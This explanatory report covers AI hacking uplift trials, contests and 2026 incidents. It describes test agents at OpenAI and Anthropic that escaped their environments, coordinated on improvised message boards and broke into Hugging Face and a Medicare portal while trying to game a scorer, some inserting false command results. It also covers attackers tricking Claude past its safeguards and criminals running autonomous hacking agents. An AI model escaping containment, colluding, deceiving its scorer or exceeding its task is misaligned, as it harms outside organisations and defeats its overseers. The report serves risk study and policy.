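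Once people can hand the whole task to an AI agent, measuring uplift becomes nearly the same as measuring autonomy. If novices almost never succeed without AI and each of them just gives an agent the goal, the uplift is close to the agent's success rate when it works alone, unless the model refuses or the novice interferes.

Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, in which they decide by chance who gets AI so that the two groups are otherwise similar on average. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who had run such studies. One stressed that uplift is always relative to the tools the control group already has. For example, programmers had autocomplete before AI assistants, and the novices without AI in a biology study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) could still use the internet.

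### Contests between people and agents

Before anyone published a randomised trial of hacking, the closest evidence came from contests. In March 2025 Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, and Hack The Box, which runs hacking exercises, held a 48-hour contest in which AI agents and human teams attempted 20 challenges. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that AI would solve about half of them, but four of the seven agents solved 19, according to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19. It also reports that 19 of about 150 active human teams solved all 20, which left the best agent in 20th place.

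The challenges covered only cryptography and reverse engineering, and agents could solve them without contacting another machine. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* calls them easy and says people far outperformed AI on "the final multi-step challenges". But both organisers describe a single challenge that no agent solved, and Hack The Box could only guess why. The contest is therefore weak evidence that agents were worse than people at long tasks.

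In a harder contest the following week, the best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th among 8,129 registered teams. About two-thirds of the challenges involved external machines. Palisade's own agents were not built to handle these and solved five challenges at most, so some of the failures came from the software around the models. Anthropic describes a similar limit in a June 2025 contest between technology companies. Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more over the next two days, and it finished 39th.

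These contests pitted people against AI working alone. In NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box held in November 2025, people oversaw the AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the analysis covered 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams. Its *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%.

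The smaller gap at the top might mean that AI helps weaker hackers more. But the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that entered with it may have been more skilled or more determined to begin with. The top 5% is also only six of the 120 teams.

### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial that avoids this self-selection problem. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI. The participants were either novices or technical users, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they worked on three attack chains, which covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They had eight hours. The AI models, which participants used as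 chatbots, included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Outcome | Novices | Technical users |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge, with AI against without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

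The differences in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. But an uplift of 18 percentage points would matter if it were real, and a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. If the two tiers were equally large, each of the four groups would have had about 39 people. If 20% of novices then finished the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to 38 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 18 points, the trial would have needed about 190 novices, which is more than its total number of participants.

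The evidence that novices gain more than technical users is weaker still. The 13-point gap between their gains (18 and 5 points) would have a margin of error of around 30 points with groups of that size. RAND's sample was not unusually small, since the median was 110 participants among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

The speed figures were also not statistically significant, and they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but not after people who failed are excluded. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their slower times would count only in the AI group. The true speed-up for a novice who could have finished either way might then be larger than 2.2 times.

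On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed, so the trial could hardly measure uplift and could not rule out rare successes. Even if all of the 78 or so people with AI had failed, the true success rate could have been nearly 4%. At that rate, hundreds of attackers would succeed if 10,000 people tried. The average result among volunteers can therefore look reassuring even if a small minority becomes dangerous. Criminals may also have stronger motives and more time than the volunteers.

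Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. A biology laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 also found more evidence of progress on intermediate steps than of completed procedures. If the pattern is real, chatbots of that period may have increased the number of people who attempt an attack more than the share who succeed. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

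Half the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the help people got from models with their safeguards on, and can't show how much higher uplift would have been without refusals. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would not show this either, because participants who got further into an attack probably asked for more dangerous help.

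### The retest without novices

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and that the computing for all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only to get around processes that had stopped responding.

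| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models | From about August 2025 | Available by April 2026 |
| What the AI did | Answered questions as a chatbot | Ran commands and reacted to the results |
| Who directed it | Novices and technical users | RAND's researchers |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody solved them | The agent solved all of them |

At least three things changed at once, so the retest can't show which one changed the result. The newer models may have been better at hacking. An agent can also test an idea within seconds and read the exact error message, while a chatbot depends on a person to copy commands and results back and forth. And there was no longer a novice to make mistakes, such as abandoning a good approach too early.

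To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary them one at a time. They could run Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code to see whether it also solved the challenges. They could then give novices Opus 4.6, some as a chatbot and some as an agent. If Opus 4.1 succeeded as an agent, the trial's low completion rates would be due more to the chatbot format, or the people using it, than to the models' ability. In the earlier comparison on a university network, two agents using GPT-5 had very different scores, so the agent software can matter a great deal.

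RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible because the prompts needed no expertise, but no novice took part in the retest. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, and they could recognise when a process had stalled. A novice might wait for hours or give the agent useless instructions. On the scale of autonomy introduced earlier, the retest was a whole attack under human direction, although the people directing it did very little.

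In one case, an AI model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target. RAND warns that agents could similarly exploit systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Because the second model had a head start, its time and cost may understate what a fresh attack would need.

RAND also goes beyond its results when it says that unskilled novices could probably exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". The retest makes this claim more plausible, but its targets had no active defenders. RAND recommends including them in future tests.

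### How an accurate trial goes out of date

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, about nine months after the newest models in it came out. In February, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown nearly fourfold in those nine months. Claude Opus 4.6, which helped solve all of RAND's challenges, had been available since February.

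The trial's results could therefore be accurate for chatbots in late 2025 and still mislead anyone who read them as an estimate of the risk in mid-2026. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on a new model within days, but to repeat a trial they have to recruit new participants, because the old ones have already seen the tasks. RAND's retest was quick because it had no human participants, but without them it could not update the estimate of uplift.

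People's skill with AI can change over time, as can the models. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they might use it a few years after a model's release. A trial with first-time users mostly measures current use, but a government deciding whether to allow a release needs to know how well people might use the model in later years.

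The AI can change during a trial. A specialist working on a cybersecurity study said that a model the team had planned to use began refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update comes halfway through a trial, the result averages over two different versions. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers could give researchers access to fixed versions for the length of a study.

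Stronger safeguards could also make a trial's estimate too high if models become more capable but refuse more often. How long that protection lasts depends partly on open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks but performed only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated network. If GLM-5.2 also matches Opus 4.6 on RAND's challenges, people could download a model able to solve them the same month RAND published its retest.

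## Test agents that broke into outside systems

The university in Lin and colleagues' study had agreed to let agents attack its network. In 2026, agents that developers were testing or training also broke into outside systems without the owners' permission. These incidents are a different kind of evidence from test scores because they directly affected outsiders. They also involved the highest degree of autonomy, since nobody had picked the targets.

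### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws, to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that the results would show everything the models could do. Each agent had an isolated environment without direct internet access and was told to attack one program through one specified flaw.

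Some of those flaws probably can't be exploited. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get credit. They turned an internal service that supplied them with software into a message board, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from one such process to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

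OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board, so the 90% figure applies to a group that had mostly been looking for ways to cheat already.

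Sharing discoveries made the agents more dangerous than the same number working alone. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of finding a way into a network. About seven would get in if they worked separately, but all 700 could if the first to succeed told the others. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task, because the results would help the rest.

### What the agents were after

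OpenAI says the agents wanted to find solutions online, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought they were after benchmark materials and reference solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, but they assumed the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags without attacking anyone.

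This explanation fits the scale of the attack better, because a way to fool the scorer would have helped hundreds of agents with different tasks, while the solution to one task would have helped only the agents assigned that task.

The evidence on motive is less reliable than the counts of messages and participants. The investigators took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. Most of the roughly 1,300 records of agents' runs were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. It made several errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the records also contained false command results, which agents had inserted while testing ways to deceive the scorer.

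### Missed warnings

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the software service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

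Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them. The companies established only then that they were investigating the same incident.

AISI's simulated networks had no people defending them, so a break-in at a real company with defenders is useful evidence. The agents were inside for about two and a half days before Hugging Face shut them out. It is unclear how much longer they would have continued, because many of their runs had ended early on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not determine.

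### Medicare and the other cases

In an earlier incident in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health system, though nobody had asked it to hack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released by the Australian government. The agent was researching medical spending on 19 June and broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from a government institute. It retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

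OpenAI discovered the breach in August, when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September at an inbox for public tips, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the breach was one of at least four cases known by September in which agents had accessed Australian government sites. After a later intrusion into a crime-statistics database, OpenAI notified the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, a speed it credited to new real-time monitoring.

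Anthropic's incidents began even earlier, in April. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google also had incidents, which were tied to the evaluator Irregular. Cases that share an evaluator may share a configuration error, so they are weaker evidence of a general tendency than the same number of unrelated cases.

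The number of incidents is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California alleges OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had disclosed only 27 cases publicly. The larger figure counts losses of control, not successful attacks, and OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so the rate per run would be tiny. But the Medicare breach went unnoticed for almost two months, and there may be other breaches no one has found.

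### What AISI observed in its own tests

Accidents don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody decided in advance what to count. AISI has two sets of observations that give rates. In August, it reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of its cyber tests. That is about 8% of runs, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%. An unsanctioned action doesn't have to involve a break-in, so this is not the rate of attacks. Wijk and colleagues cite AISI's report as a sign that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

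In September, AISI reported on a full simulation in which agents had a chance to attack targets outside their task. Nobody had asked for the supply-chain attack, which involved tampering with software that others trust and install. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's figures count only completed attacks, so the fourfold increase could reflect Astra's greater skill, a greater willingness to leave its task, or both. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. Astra would pose a greater risk to people outside the test in each case. To reduce that risk, developers could try to train a more willing model to stay within its task more reliably, but one that was only more skilled would mainly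 need stronger containment.

### Were the agents only following orders?

Some specialists think "rogue" is the wrong word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent cheated to do what it had been asked to do. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, removed their safeguards and given some of them impossible tasks. On this view, the incident is evidence of a badly run test, and we can learn little from it about agents in ordinary use.

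OpenAI offers some support for this. In preliminary experiments after the incident, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for its public models. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These are OpenAI's own results. A hundredfold reduction also may not be enough at scale. If 3% of 30,000 agents would otherwise attack outside systems, about nine still would.

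However, the agents went beyond their instructions, which restricted them to one specified flaw and did not mention Hugging Face. The Medicare agent also went beyond its task, which was research. In May, another OpenAI agent tried to break out of its environment because it could not open linked files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. That attempt failed, but it shows that an agent can turn to hacking when an ordinary task is blocked. Both of these agents were still internal to OpenAI and lacked the protections that customers' agents have.

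A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His company still had to find out what someone else's agent had done to its servers. The attack required both careless testing and a capable agent, because an agent that could not hack would have stayed inside even a badly designed test environment.

These cases support the claim that hacking came first, although several of the agents hacked only to get past an obstacle. Any agent that works on a computer could do the same, whatever its job is. The evidence is somewhat skewed, though, because developers test agents on computers, so accidents happen there. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that losses of control had so far occurred in cyberspace but could easily occur in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

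### Damage and reaction

The measured damage was small compared with the official response.

| Incident | Known effect on outsiders | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Commands run on 41 server processes, four private code repositories downloaded, five customer datasets accessed | OpenAI shut down the research model, 15 US states demanded answers and California sued |
| Medicare portal | Non-public statistics and internal files read, no patient records known to be accessed | Australia ordered an urgent review and plans a new regulator |
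| Anthropic's evaluations | Three organisations breached, a malicious package run on 15 systems | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training |

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

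OpenAI's stronger security did not prevent another escape on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. By 1 December, AISI had tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, so work on such models had evidently continued or resumed.

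These pauses were partly a response to breaches that had already affected outsiders and partly a precaution against worse ones. The developers probably lost more from the pauses than the victims lost from the breaches, although neither side's losses are known.

Australia's response went furthest. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It plans mandatory safety standards, compulsory incident reporting and a regulator that can test models itself. It will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious misconduct by its AI. The prime minister nevertheless described the hack as minor. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties.

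California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", citing OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. The state also seeks a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which could matter far more than the penalties.

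A strong reaction to limited damage can be reasonable. The agents that reached Hugging Face's systems were looking for clues about a scoring program, not seeking ransom or sabotage. Someone with the same access and worse aims could have done much more harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No incident so far has come close to what he forecast.

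Fear of autonomous attacks can also lead people to suspect them when systems fail for other reasons. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes speculation after technical failures at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November. The US homeland security secretary said a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible, though he himself was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigators and the companies traced the regulator's failure to a router installation, JPMorgan's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a lack of network capacity.

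## Attacks by criminals and states using AI agents

By the time of those failures in November, criminals and spies were using AI agents against hundreds of real organisations. The people running these agents wanted them to break in, unlike the people running the agents that broke out of tests. In some campaigns the operator checked every result, and in others they typed one line and let the agent work unsupervised.

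### Attacks that people steered

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it calls GTG-1002. The targets were technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented'* quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of security firms testing defences. They broke in and stole sensitive information in only a few cases, according to Realtid's *"Ett knapptryck"*, a Swedish summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

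If people's time were the only limit on the campaign, a team that did 10–20% of the work itself could attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes made up results and the hackers had to check its work. If a team doing 10% of the work spent an equal amount of time on checks, the gain would fall from ten times to five.

Anthropic later gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although the group had used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors do. The campaign stood out because an agent coordinated those techniques. A month after Anthropic's report, Axios still judged fully autonomous attacks to be out of reach because attackers needed special tools, human operators or ways to trick the model.

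Other attackers soon worked in a similar way. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, a single operator used Claude Code to break in and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. Gadget's *AI hacking has crossed over* reports that AI executed 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Trend Micro found two more groups independently using agents against governments and financial organisations in Latin America.

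In November 2026, Kaspersky, another security company, described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese-speaking hackers broke in by hand and looked around for about a day, work that agents usually do, then paused for two weeks. They then installed software controlled by an agent built with CyberStrikeAI, a free hacking tool. The agent secured lasting access within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it took less than an hour to move between machines, collect passwords and copy a database.

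Few of the accounts Anthropic banned had used AI to move between machines. The Kaspersky case shows that an agent can do this quickly on a real network, although schools and universities may not watch their networks as closely as banks do.

### ARTEX and the gap between 9 and 140 victims

ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, in which specialists break into a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer published it in July 2026. It has no built-in AI model, so users connect it to one they choose. Several agents then divide the work and share their findings.

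CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a Chinese espionage group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used a single ARTEX control server to attack more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and US defence contractors, in at least 14 countries.

A person gave the agent its orders. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered contain instructions in Chinese, including one to find computers that did not have CrowdStrike's security software. When the group attacked a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent login keys from a 2022 file. The body had probably never replaced those keys, and the agent used them to read officials' mail.

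Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that a person hacking by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. An agent may waste many of its commands, so the group did not necessarily break into proportionally more organisations. In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the 100 million that AISI budgeted for its simulated company network, The Last Ones. Part of the difference may come from agents rereading the same text at every step.

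CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations in its report, but told CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140. In the nine cases, CrowdStrike established what the intruders did once inside, such as installing a backdoor, a hidden way to return. The larger figure also includes organisations where CrowdStrike had evidence of a successful intrusion but only moderate confidence in it.

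These are 4.5% and 70% of 200 targets. The lower figure is best read as a minimum, because a security company can confirm what intruders did only where it can examine the victim's machines. The higher figure could be too high if it relies partly on agents' own claims of success, which were often false in the GTG-1002 campaign. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Meyers also said that some attacks on South Korean foreign-policy organisations succeeded, but he did not name the victims or disclose how much they lost.

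An unrelated attacker had already used ARTEX against South Korean banks. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) reports that the attacks affected about 25,000 customers at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana. The exposed data at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. Experts said the attacker had targeted less secure supporting networks instead of the banks' core systems, which limited the damage.

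CrowdStrike thinks the attacker behind the South Korean bank hacks may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China, who also used Claude Code. According to *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026), the user had asked Claude to write a CV that gave an age and a home town, and had asked it where people sell stolen Korean data. A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. South Korean police opened an investigation in October.

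The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed data on about 67,000 people. The three banks' figures add up to about 38% of that total, so the rest must come from other institutions or later counts.

News reports disagree about another case in the alert, an attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* quotes the FBI as saying that it "involved attempted authentication" against them. The figure therefore counts the environments the attackers tried to access, not confirmed breaches.

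The FBI also says some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX is noisy and may trigger alerts, but its speed leaves defenders little time to respond.

### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

Cairn, another free program, lets users leave even more to the agent. It gives a model a goal, and the model chooses one action at a time until it decides it has succeeded, runs out of options or is told to stop.

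In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen Cairn control panels that hackers had left open on the internet, and watched the hackers at work. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes the most active hacker, who outlined the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters and then set agents to attack e-commerce websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Between 25 September and mid-October, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at over 100 companies. Fagerland estimated that the agents used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

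| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100 ÷ 1,200 | about 8% |
| Cost per target | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 | about $4 |
| Cost per breach | $5,000 ÷ 100 | $50 |

NorForge's own count is slightly different. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* says this hacker ran 1,139 of the 1,269 attacks that the company tracked, and that about 10% of attacks succeeded on average. At that rate, the hacker would have made about 114 breaches at $44 each, so the choice of count hardly affects the cost per breach.

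The average attack lasted a little under 23 hours, so 1,200 attempts would take one person up to 27,600 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. The agents finished in about three weeks, so around 55 attacks must have been running at any given time. A human hacker who spent a day on each site and failed 11 times out of 12 would probably give up, but at $4 a target, the agents' failures cost almost nothing.

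The $50 covers only tokens, not servers or the hacker's time, and many of the 100 breaches may have been worth nothing to the hacker. Reuters could not determine how much data the agents took. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the agents had reached a separate site that held only product support information. Deere, the farm equipment maker, had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive data. Cummins, an engine manufacturer, was investigating a possible attack on a supplier's website. However, another Cairn user whom Fagerland watched did steal a large collection of credit card data.

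Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, investigated a different Cairn user, probably a spy or a small team of spies. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that these attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September. They breached 10 of the organisations, often after typing little more than a web address and a one-line goal. At a US teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million members' records. At a standards body, the attackers overwrote a document in a live ballot.

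| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Organisations breached | Share breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, with ARTEX | over 200 | 9 confirmed, about 140 including weaker evidence | 4.5% to 70% |
| E-commerce hacker, with Cairn | over 1,200 | over 100 | about 8% |
| Suspected spies, with Cairn | at least 19 | 10 | up to 53% |

These rates are a poor guide to which agent was best. The suspected spies picked a few specific targets, while the e-commerce hacker could go after any shop that happened to be vulnerable. The spies also retried some targets with a stronger model and sometimes gave the agent information they already had. Before it started on one semiconductor equipment supplier, they gave it shared passwords and the addresses of the company's remote-access servers.

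The researchers also disagree about how skilled the agents were. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of weaknesses they targeted but had not made the attacks more complex, because the agents relied on familiar flaws and weak passwords. Fagerland was more impressed, describing a case in which the agents failed to break into a large company's main application, searched for related systems, found a control panel and reported exploiting a subtle weakness in it after hours of trial and error. Both may be right, since agents that mostly use familiar methods can occasionally find a new one.

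### From patch to attack without a person

People chose the targets in all of these campaigns. Google's threat analysts published three reports in 2026 that show changes over the year in the most autonomous attacks they had seen.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computers. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check. The report expresses high confidence that AI helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. A person could have written in that style but is unlikely to have made up an official-looking score. Google warned the tool's maker, which may have stopped the attack before it began, and there are no known victims. People planned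 the operation, and AI helped only with individual steps.

The same report covers PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and taps the locations given in the model's output. The model chooses actions during the attack. Google found no infected apps in its store.

In September, Google's analysts had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. But they had seen a case that came close, in which a criminal working from a victim's cloud servers used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The AI agents scanned for vulnerable systems, fixed their own technical problems and disguised the source of the traffic.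 The attack compromised thousands of credentials.

By November, Google analysts had found an AI agent that compares patched and unpatched software, writes an exploit and launches it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* quotes them as saying the agent did this "without a human in the loop for the first time". They found it on an exposed server, where comments in Russian described it as a pilot. The server also held victims' data, but attackers could have stolen it without using the agent.

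Even this operator had apparently chosen a type of victim, because the data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. In another case, Unit 42 found that a hacker had let an agent running DeepSeek search for vulnerable targets, collect tools and begin attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual work. So far, there is less evidence of harm from agents that chose their own targets than from agents that people directed at a victim.

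### Totals and losses

CrowdStrike observed roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October up to about the 29th, according to The Vanguard USA. At that rate, October would have ended with about 135, three times as many as September. The company can't be counting every targeted organisation as a separate attack, because Vapor Panda alone had more than 200 targets in October. Some of the increase may be due to better detection, because ARTEX had been available only since July and investigators were still learning what traces it leaves.

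Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. If zero-days appeared independently and at the old rate, a month with 22 or more would occur about once every 30,000 months, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. But AI may not explain all of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* reports that CrowdStrike had already recorded a 42% rise in zero-day exploitation from 2024 to 2025, before the most capable models were used to search for flaws.

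Attackers had made little use of the many flaws AI was finding for defenders. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on only 14 of them (1.3%), about the usual rate for all vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing's more than 23,000 findings had led to 126 published vulnerabilities and one confirmed attack. However, these counts mostly cover flaws that defenders found, because a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it.

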